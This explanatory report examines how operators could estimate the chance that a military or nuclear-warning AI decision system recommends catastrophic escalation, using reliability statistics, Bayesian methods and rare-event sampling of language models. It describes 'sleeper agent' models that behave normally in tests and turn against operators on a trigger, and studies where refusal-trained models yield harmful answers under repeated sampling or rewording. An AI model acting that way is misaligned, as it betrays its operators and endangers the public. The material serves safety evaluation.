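# Estimating how likely one's own AI decision system is to escalate in a crisis

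## What exactly would an operator have to measure?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse intelligence, rank targets and draft plans, and several governments are considering what it could add to the warning networks and command links around their nuclear weapons. A decision system is an AI system that has learned its behaviour from data and either chooses actions or recommends them to a human who decides. Its operator has most reason to fear a catastrophic action, which is an action or recommendation that, if someone carries it out, starts or sharply widens a war the operator did not intend. A government would want to know how likely that is before relying on the system, but crises between major powers are rare, and a new system has not been used in one.

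Suppose a state builds a system to read satellite and radar data, judge whether a missile attack is under way and give duty officers a ranked list of responses. The system runs for six quiet years. It tracks other countries' test launches, flags the occasional faulty sensor and is used in exercises, while its engineers replay old recordings and feed it simulated attacks. Its recommendations look sensible throughout. In the seventh year, two nuclear powers begin shooting at each other, and the system receives the kind of data it was built for for the first time.

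Part of this job can be based on data. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that software can compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches. But telling whether a launch is a test or an attack takes political and military context that, Agahi warns, an AI system may lack. There is even less data for recommending a response, because nobody has a record of good and bad responses to nuclear attacks.

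### Why the code does not hold the answer

Older automation ran on written rules. Most accounts of Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system, describe something close to one long rule. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) says that on detecting a nuclear attack, the system would notify the General Staff and wait for a response, and if none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. (Accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and on whether Moscow ever fully deployed it.) An engineer who has such a rule can work out what the system will do in a case that has never occurred. If the sensors report an attack and the General Staff stays silent, authority passes to local commanders, whether the generals are dead or a cable has failed. The design may be terrible even though its behaviour is predictable. Written rules don't guarantee accurate warnings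 either. In 1983 the Soviet warning system Oko, which used no machine learning, reported an American attack that wasn't happening.

A learned system also has code, but most of it specifies how to multiply and add. What the system does in a given situation depends on millions or billions of numbers, which training has adjusted until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside such a system, but they cannot yet predict from these numbers what it will recommend when a radar station goes dark during a border war. To find out, someone has to put the system in that situation, or a similar one, and see what it recommends.

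The result therefore depends on which situations the testers try. The input distribution is the range of situations a system meets and how often each occurs. In peacetime, a warning system's inputs are almost all uneventful, apart from occasional test launches and sensor faults. In a crisis, forces go on alert, the enemy jams radars, reports arrive late or contradict each other, and a launch that would have been a test last month may not be a test now. A difference between the situations used in training or testing and those met in use is called a distribution shift. Horowitz observes that any algorithm for nuclear warning would have to train on simulated data, because there is no large dataset of nuclear attacks, and that this raises the risk of an accident. Such a system would face a distribution shift of unknown size from its first day in use.

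*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example of how a shift does damage. Developers reward a system for decisions that agree with existing doctrine, and it learns to make them. It then meets an adversary with irregular tactics, which by their nature were hard to include in the training data. Agreeing with doctrine was the right goal for the cases in training but is a poor guide outside them.

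The worst behaviour usually lies in the tail, the rare, extreme end of a distribution. A combination of a blinded satellite, a missile over the sea and a silent hotline might occur only once in ten million peacetime readings, so testers could reasonably ignore it, but during a war it might occur every hour.

### One situation or all of them

Two different quantities go by the name of failure probability, and they need different tests. Many current systems, language models among them, pick their outputs partly at random, so that the same input can produce a cautious recommendation ninety-nine times and a reckless one the hundredth. An operator can therefore take one scenario, run it a million times and count. That gives the chance of a bad output on one fixed input. What the operator needs is the chance over all the inputs a crisis may bring, which is an average:

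P = sum over all situations x of D(x) × q(x)

Here D(x) is how often situation x occurs in the input distribution, and q(x) is the chance of a catastrophic action when it does. Repeating one scenario measures q(x) very precisely for that scenario, but leaves D(x) and every other q(x) unknown.

Suppose one system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong in every situation, while another always goes wrong in one situation out of every 100,000 and never in the rest. Both have the same average failure rate. In a million runs of one scenario, the first system would fail about ten times. The second would almost certainly not fail at all, unless the testers had happened to choose a situation where it always fails. A system with no randomness is always of the second kind, because q(x) is either 0 or 1 and all the uncertainty is about which situations will arise.

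An enemy can make this worse by choosing some of the inputs. Horowitz lists spoofing by adversaries or third parties among the dangers of AI in early warning. An adversary who found the second system's fatal situation could stage it at will, and the reassuring average would then no longer indicate the risk. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a deliberate version, the "sleeper agent", a model that someone has tampered with so that it behaves normally during testing but turns against its operators when a particular trigger appears.

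### Four factors

The escalation probability is the chance that a decision system takes or recommends a catastrophic action, given that a crisis is under way. It can refer to a single decision or to a whole crisis, and the two figures may differ a thousandfold. To get from there to a yearly risk, an operator needs four numbers: how many crises come per year (C), how many decisions the system makes in each (N), the escalation probability per decision (p), and the chance that no human stops the action (m). As long as the result is small,

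yearly risk ≈ C × N × p × m

A "decision" is any occasion on which the system could produce a catastrophic action, including each fresh assessment and each reordered list of options. In this example, there is one crisis every five years (C = 0.2), the system makes 1,000 decisions per crisis (about three an hour if the crisis lasts two weeks), and the chance that a decision produces a catastrophic action (p) is 1 in 100,000. If nobody checks the decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophic action is about 1% per crisis and 0.2% per year. A human who catches nine errors in ten reduces the yearly chance to 0.02%.

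All of these values are invented. With the other assumptions fixed, the result moves with p as follows.

| Escalation probability per decision | Risk per crisis, no human check | Risk per year, no human check | Risk per year, human catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 13% | 1.9% |

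A system that goes wrong once in 1,000 decisions would more likely than not produce a catastrophic action in its first crisis, even though that error rate would seem excellent in most office work.

The arithmetic also treats decisions as independent, which is too simple. Suppose that 999 crises in 1,000 are harmless, but the remaining one confuses the system and gives each decision a 1% chance of a catastrophic action. The average per decision is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of a catastrophic action in a given crisis falls to 0.1% because the failures are concentrated in one crisis. In that crisis, about ten of the system's 1,000 decisions would be catastrophic, and a reviewer who catches nine in ten would miss at least one 63% of the time. Human review therefore cuts the risk by a little over a third, rather than the nine tenths calculated by simple multiplication.

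A state may also want to use this risk to frighten a rival, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. The probability of escalation must then be high enough to frighten the rival, but if it is too high it may bring on the war. States have reason to be tempted. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report a survey experiment in which British members of parliament and the general public found Russian nuclear threats more credible, and were more willing to back down, when automation would carry them out.

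N is the easiest of these quantities to measure in peacetime. An operator can use exercises and system logs to find out how often officers consult the system, and can cap the number, though frightened people may ask more questions than people in an exercise. The operator has to estimate C from history, and no test will improve on that estimate. C may also change if a government that trusts its new system takes risks it would once have avoided.

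Engineers can measure fairly well how often the system fails on recorded and simulated inputs, but p is the failure rate on real crisis inputs, which no peacetime test can sample. The last factor, m, can be measured only in part. An exercise director can insert false recommendations and count how many the officers catch, but the officers know that no missiles are coming. Horowitz expects militaries to train operators against automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to doubt it, but whether such training holds under real fear is a separate question.

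### Systems that act and systems that advise

The warning system in the example only advises, which sounds much safer than a system that acts, because nothing happens until a human agrees. If the system acted on its own, a human would have to notice an error and intervene in time.

US policy relies on this difference. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that this does not require manual control, so a human may assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say the directive does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, propose targets or rank courses of action. They think this is a mistake because such systems "structure the decision space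 before the human enters it".

In one of their illustrations, an analyst asks for strike options against a target that is about to move, using only the forces already in place. The system offers a revised plan, notes that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and gives a new estimate of civilian harm. The officers still make the decision, but they choose between options the system selected and rely on an estimate it made.

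This complicates measurement in two ways. First, p and m are no longer independent. If the system has misread an exercise as preparation for an attack, the misreading shapes both its recommendation and the picture of events that the officers use to check it, so they will tend to miss the errors that matter. A catch rate measured on crude planted errors would then overstate how often they catch such errors.

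It is also unclear what to count. A system that controls weapons either fires them or does not, but the output of a system that only gives advice is harder to classify. It can rank a limited strike second among five options, leave out the option of waiting, or state 95% confidence when 60% was warranted, and any of these might tip a frightened government into war. Two honest testers could disagree on whether the same output contained a catastrophic action. An operator therefore has to set the rule for counting before the tests begin, and a poor rule will make the resulting figure unreliable.

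### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

Advisory AI is used in conventional war. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quoted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as saying in effect that Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and that national security agencies used its models for intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning. Agahi writes that the US military used AI during the 2026 war against Iran to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster.

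The nuclear side is harder to observe. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American nuclear command, control and communications comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which the Pentagon is now replacing. The early-warning part already detects and tracks possible launches semi-automatically, while human operators interpret the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes AI as already present in some components of the command network. Agahi mentions two projects that would add more: machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks, and a plan by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for AI that would connect satellite, radar and other intelligence data. Unlike the system in the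 example, neither recommends a response.

Analysts disagree about how fast militaries are adding AI to nuclear systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, with some progress in the cybersecurity of nuclear command. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into both conventional and nuclear command. Both can be right if most of the AI being added is supporting software a few steps away from a launch order. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) sees the problem in those supporting steps, because they affect how leaders read a warning, and adds that the old assumption that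 such technology can be adequately tested may no longer hold.

Horowitz is less worried, at least about states that are confident they could retaliate after a first strike. He argues that militaries want their systems to work, and that the difficulty of validating AI has slowed its adoption in the United States. This is a fair argument about launch decisions, but it is weaker for advisory tools, which the US military has adopted quickly.

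Official statements mostly concern the launch decision. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz counts France, China, Britain and the United States among the states that have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Despite these declarations, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have made no formal commitments to renounce such uses. Governments also haven't agreed on what a human in the loop has to do in such decisions.

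Other ideas remain proposals. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June 2026 to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). But Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own "dead hand", an automated retaliation system like Perimeter.

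Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing its major systems by January 2028. Meanwhile, the Pentagon wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues, who describe both documents, note that the statute counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so a tool on a few consoles in a warning centre might never qualify.

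## How many failure-free tests would show that escalation is rare?

An operator who can't sample real crises can run the decision system through simulated ones and count the catastrophic actions. If the count is zero, the escalation probability could still be above zero, but the result limits how high it can plausibly be.

If the system takes a catastrophic action in a share p of crises, it gets through one crisis cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n independent crises with probability (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a long clean run unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject every value of p that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest value they cannot reject is the zero-failure bound:

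(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Medicine has used this result for decades. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for small trials in which no patient has the side effect being studied. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the short version, the "rule of 3", for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

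A system that goes through 300 crises without escalating could still have a 1% chance of escalating in each crisis. Showing that the chance is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 crises without escalation. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so about 50% more crises are needed. The last column of the table shows how long an operator would wait for that many real crises if one occurred every five years.

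| Escalation probability per crisis | Clean crises needed (95% confidence) | Clean crises needed (99% confidence) | Waiting time for real crises (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 1,500 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 15,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 150,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 15 million years |

Counting whole crises is safer than counting single decisions, because failures may be concentrated in one crisis. At 1,000 decisions per crisis, 300 crises contain 300,000 decisions. Treating each decision as a separate test would give a bound of 1 in 100,000 per decision, which is too optimistic.

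Even with 95% confidence, a system that escalates in 1% of crises has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. A ministry that tests twenty such systems should expect to approve about one, and a contractor who resubmits a new version after every failure will probably get one through eventually.

Failure-free tests become weaker evidence as the harm gets rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates this with AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that ask a language model for harmful output. When comparing a failure rate of one in 1,000 prompts with one in 2,000, a failure-free result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, where 1 would mean no change. Such tests can still rule out higher rates, and Kaur shows that 299 failure-free prompts are enough to rule out a 1% harm rate with 95% confidence. Likewise, a few hundred independent test crises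 without escalation would be good evidence that a system isn't reckless, but almost no evidence that it escalates less than once in 100,000 crises.

### Flight computers and reactor software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines this problem for computers used in aircraft, nuclear reactors and the arming of nuclear warheads. Its standard example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. One failure is too few to support a reliable conclusion, so a properly designed test with 10,000 copies would take 342 years.

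Butler and Finelli then considered two ways to avoid the waiting time. One is to measure how a program improves as programmers fix its bugs, then extrapolate the trend. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend held, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

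The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible test can establish independence at the level an aircraft needs. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, they will fail together once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, engineers would most likely see no joint failure in a century of testing, and they would overrate the pair's reliability a thousandfold.

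Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why versions of a program fail together even when the teams that write them never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, and the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

Copies of one AI model are an extreme case, because they have identical trained parameters and differ only in the random choice of outputs. If the system has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in every situation, a majority vote of three copies cuts the failure rate to about 3 in 10 billion. If it instead always fails in one situation out of 100,000, the vote does not help, because all three copies choose the same catastrophic action. For the same reason, a second copy in another command post would not be an independent check.

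*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes a better way to back up a complex system, which is to pair it with one so simple that it might be provably correct. If the complex system fails once in 10,000 demands and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a flaw, the pair fails at most about once in a million demands, provided the two risks are unrelated. A lock that blocks launch orders could work this way. But nobody has a simple, provable rule for recognising a bad strike recommendation, so this approach would do little for a system that only advises.

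Large test campaigns are possible when the required reliability is more modest. Littlewood's main example is the software that shuts down Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in an emergency. Like a crisis decision system, it is rarely called on to act. Supporting a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free demands, and engineers ran a campaign of about that size after the plant was licensed. During licensing, the experts had many test results, but the tests did not mirror the demands a real reactor would make, and the experts accepted only the weaker claim of 1 in 1,000.

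### From a clean record to a forecast

The zero-failure bound does not tell a government how likely the system is to get through the next crisis. To calculate that, Littlewood and Strigini use Bayes' theorem, which needs a prior: a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before testing began. They choose a flat prior, which treats all failure rates from zero upwards as equally plausible. A clean run of length t₀ then makes a failure rate λ less plausible by the factor e^(−λt₀). Averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives the chance of no failure for a further time t:

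P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one.

The formula gives better odds when few crises are expected. After 300 independent, realistic crises without a failure, the chance of getting through another 300 without one is only 50%, but the chance of getting through the next ten is 97%. At one crisis every five years, ten crises would cover half a century. Many governments would accept those odds for an ordinary system, though perhaps not for one that could start a nuclear war. The warning system's six quiet years in the earlier example do not count toward the 300, because they contained no crisis.

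Littlewood and Strigini admit that their prior is unrealistic. It sets no upper limit on the failure rate, so it gives most of its weight to absurdly unreliable systems, and an operator may have good reason to expect better. They therefore ask what someone would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. One prior that leads to this conclusion already puts the chance at 46% before the test. Similarly, an official who concludes from a few hundred simulated crises that the risk of escalation is one in a million must have nearly believed it already.

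Aviation can build up confidence from real use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how test flights may justify the first six months of service for a few aircraft, and how those six months may then justify the next six for a larger fleet. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014. A crisis decision system might go five years between its first and second real crises, so it would gather this kind of evidence far more slowly.

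Later researchers tried to make the prior easier to defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000, and then accepts the worst conclusion allowed by any prior that fits them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares this approach with using a flat prior. With the flat prior, an assessor needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also succeed. An assessor who keeps only the total probability that the flat prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rates needs between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges. The roughly tenfold difference comes from the flat prior's assumptions about how probability is spread within each range.

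Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, also allow for doubt about whether the tests are independent. In one example, an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that successes and failures come in clusters. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises and then falls towards zero.

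After enough independent tests, even a good system with a small failure rate should have failed at least once. But if the tests all pass or fail together, even a bad system can easily pass every test, however many there are, because passing the first means passing the rest. With such perfectly correlated tests, a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of them.

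Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that the problem is smaller if the assessor can justify some chance that the software has no faults. But Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, considers such perfection possible for "sufficiently simple software", and a model with billions of adjustable numbers is hardly simple.

### When 10,000 runs are worth 100

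Running the same scenario repeatedly is the easiest way to end up with correlated tests. Suppose an operator writes 50 crisis scenarios and runs the system through each one 200 times without a catastrophic action. Applying the 3/n rule to all 10,000 runs would give a bound of 0.03%, but the runs cover only 50 different crises.

Survey statisticians have long had a correction for this, because people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the version by the statistician Leslie Kish, called the design effect. With m runs per scenario and a within-scenario correlation ρ, it is

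design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

The correlation ρ is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if runs of the same scenario always agree. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information. With ρ = 0.5 and m = 200, the design effect is 100.5, so 10,000 runs carry as much information as about 100 independent ones, and the bound on the escalation rate is about 3%.

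One can check this without Kish's formula. Suppose the system is safe in most scenarios but fails half the time in a few bad ones, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. If one of the 50 scenarios had been bad, its 200 runs would almost certainly have exposed it. The operator can therefore conclude that the sample contains no bad scenarios, but by the 3/n rule, up to 6% of all scenarios could still be bad. Since the system fails half the time in those, its overall failure rate could be 3%.

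Other patterns can have the same correlation. If the bad scenarios range from nearly harmless to nearly always fatal, the bound may be closer to 1%, but either figure is far above 0.03%.

| Within-scenario correlation | What the 10,000 runs are worth | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 3,300 | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 480 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.93 | 54 | 5.6% |
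| 1 | 50 | 6% |

Repeating each scenario more times would barely help. Any number of runs of one scenario counts for at most 1/ρ independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between them. If the correlation is 0.5, that limit is two, so 50 scenarios count for at most 100 independent runs. Writing another 50 scenarios would halve the upper bound on the escalation rate.

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the same items ten times each. The correlation between repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Safety failures also cluster in particular prompt-model pairs. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 82% of these pairs produced no failure in three attempts, while several failed all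 three times.

Neither study tested crisis decisions. An operator whose system has passed every test can't measure the correlation directly, because there are no failures to check for clustering. The operator has to estimate it from milder errors, such as unnecessary alerts, and assume that catastrophic actions cluster to the same degree.

The scenarios can also be correlated with each other. If the same three officers write all 50 scenarios and 30 concern a blockade of the same island, a system that handles one blockade well will probably handle most of the others well. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends treating related questions as a cluster when calculating the uncertainty of a test score. If the answers within a cluster always agree, the whole cluster counts as one observation.

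### Starting again after an update

Failure-free tests are evidence only about the version of the system that was tested. Littlewood advises assessors to treat a repaired program as a new one and to count only the failure-free runs since the last change, because a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. This advice matters even more for a learned system, since retraining can change billions of parameters and nobody can list all the effects on its behaviour. A new system prompt or data feed may also alter its behaviour. If the developer updates the model twice a year and the operator wants to claim a rate of 1 in 10,000, the operator needs 30,000 new failure-free test crises after each update.

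If a failure occurs early in testing, keeping it in the record and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count from zero. In Salako and Muhammad's comparison, with the flat prior, keeping the failure means that 9,229 demands are needed in total, while restarting means that another 4,602 are needed.

An operator may still be able to reuse some of the old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a self-driving vehicle that moves to a somewhat different environment. With 200 clean scenarios in the new environment and none in the old, confidence in the vehicle's safety is 84%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old environment raises this to about 90%, and further old evidence adds little. Even this increase depends on a justified belief about how the two environments compare. The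 operator of a retrained model would need a similar reason to think that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

### If simulated crises are cheap

The waiting times for aircraft and real crises are so long because the tests run at the speed of events, but a language model can get through a simulated crisis much faster. At 1,000 decisions per crisis, 30,000 crises require 30 million decisions. If each decision takes ten seconds and 1,000 copies run in parallel, the testing takes three and a half days. With 10,000 copies, the three million crises needed for a claim of one in a million would take about five weeks. Special sampling methods could reduce the number of runs needed.

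Butler and Finelli allowed for this possibility. They calculated that testers could verify even an extremely reliable system in 16 days if it receives only one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second. They set such systems aside because a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second. A crisis decision system is closer to the system with monthly inputs, since it may go years without receiving the inputs that matter. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their own argument after two decades and agreed that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They added that they had never set a fixed limit on the reliability that tests could demonstrate.

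They thought the main doubts would shift to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the means of deciding whether an output is correct. Nobody can read 30 million recommendations, so another program would have to grade them. If the grader catches a share s of the catastrophic actions, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n). A grader that misses half of them doubles the bound, which is tolerable. But if the grader never detects that the system has left out the option of waiting, s is zero for that error, and no number of runs will show how common it is.

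The records also need to show which kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs that don't distinguish false alarms from missed alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A warning system fails both when it reports an imaginary attack and when it overlooks a real one, but the two failures endanger the operator in different ways.

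A large number of runs does not guarantee variety either. A program that produces a million crises by changing the names, dates and force sizes in 50 templates creates only 50 clusters. With a correlation of 0.5 within each template, the million crises provide about as much information as 100 independent ones, the same as the 10,000 runs. An operator would need thousands of crises that differ in ways that matter to the system, and it is hard to know in advance which differences matter.

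Even if the tests are varied enough, the bound holds only for crises drawn from the simulator's input distribution. If the simulator never combines a blinded satellite with a silent hotline, three million failure-free runs give the operator no direct evidence of what the system would recommend when both happen together.

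## Can rare failures be estimated without waiting for them to happen?

A simulator makes it easy to run many crises, but a tester who only runs them and counts failures still has to wait for a failure. If a decision system recommends a catastrophic action once in a million runs, a tester who makes 300,000 runs has a 74% chance of seeing none, and can then report only the zero-failure bound of 1 in 100,000. Physicists and engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, and they learned to make the rare event more common and correct for that afterwards, to approach it in stages, or to infer its probability from the worst cases they had seen.

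Wu and Hilton (2024) first formulated this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, calling it low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output will have some property, given an exactly specified input distribution, when random sampling would almost never produce such an output. In their experiments the model always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so only the inputs were random. Several later studies instead fix the input and study the model's random choice of outputs.

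An operator needs to sample many outputs in each situation x to measure q(x), the chance of a catastrophic action in that situation, and to test many inputs to see how q(x) varies across the input distribution.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means sampling from a version of the system that fails more often, then reweighting the results to recover the original failure rate. The tester draws k outputs from the altered version and calculates

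estimate = (1/k) × sum over the k outputs y of h(y) × original(y) / altered(y)

Here h(y) is 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't, original(y) is the probability that the original system produces that output, and altered(y) is the same probability for the altered version. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so the tester can calculate original(y) and altered(y) by running the finished text through each version and multiplying the token probabilities. If the altered version produces a catastrophic output 2,000 times as often as the original does, that output counts as one two-thousandth of a failure.

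Suppose the original system recommends a strike in 1 of 10,000 runs of a scenario, and the altered version does so in 1 of 5. Of 500 outputs from the altered version, about 100 recommend the strike. Each of these has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so they add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original rate of 1 in 10,000. The tester doesn't have to know this rate in advance, because the weights come from the token probabilities. The typical error is about 9% of that rate. To get the same precision from the original system, the tester would need about 1.25 million runs.

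This example is too favorable because the system has only one way to fail. Suppose instead that half of the original system's failures are strikes and half are omissions of the option to wait. The altered version recommends a strike in 20% of runs but leaves out waiting only once in 100,000. A set of 500 outputs will almost always contain strikes and no omissions, so the estimate will be about half the true rate. About once in 200 attempts, an omission will turn up, and its weight of 5 will push the estimate to about 1%, roughly 100 times the true rate. The average over many attempts is still correct, but an operator would probably make only one attempt.

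*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to five open models trained to refuse harmful requests, using a standard set of 313 such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave only their most likely answer, each complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. A test with one answer per request would not have shown the size of the problem or the difference between the models.

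Angell and colleagues sampled from altered versions of a model and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The reduction is much smaller than in the strike example because a real model can give harmful answers in many ways, and the altered version does not make all of them more common by the same factor.

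The benchmark for the estimates was 10,000 ordinary samples per request. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that many samples contain only one harmful answer on average, so the comparison provides little evidence about lower rates. One of the estimates is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by ordinary sampling.

In the same experiments, Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests, 25 times each. The rewordings were not meant to trick the models under test. For one request, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. If users chose among the 25 rewordings at random, the average chance would be at least 0.8%, about 8,000 times the chance with the original wording. When the researchers sampled answers to the worst rewordings in the ordinary way, harmful answers did appear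 sooner.

Two officers will describe the same radar track in different words. A very precise estimate of q(x) for one description may therefore be a poor guide to its value for another, so an operator should spread tests over many descriptions of each crisis.

The operator also needs access to the model's parameters, so a ministry that rents a closed model would need the developer's help. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. They give a formula for longer exchanges, but it requires a simulated user, which for a crisis would mean simulating frightened officers and an adversary.

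### Going further into the tail

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated much smaller probabilities in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They train the altered version to make the target event more likely, while checking that a few outputs don't come to dominate the weights. The training follows a separate signal of progress towards the event, so it can start without any examples of the event. Angell and colleagues need such examples to build their altered versions, and an operator whose system has never failed may have none.

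Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events in the outputs of two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The rarest events occur about once in a billion outputs. For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training is included. The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16 for events rarer than one in ten million.

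An error of a factor of 16 would be tolerable for many decisions. If an operator could accept a rate of 1 in 100,000, an estimate of 1 in 10 million would leave enough room for that error. But Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens, which are much easier to recognise than a bad strike recommendation.

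### Searching among situations

A tester can also apply importance sampling to the inputs, testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and giving each failure less weight. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this with maths problems that language models almost always solve. They varied the names and numbers in each problem to produce about 100,000 versions, and found that the failures clustered on particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred in versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Taking a majority vote over more answers removed random slips and made the clustering stronger.

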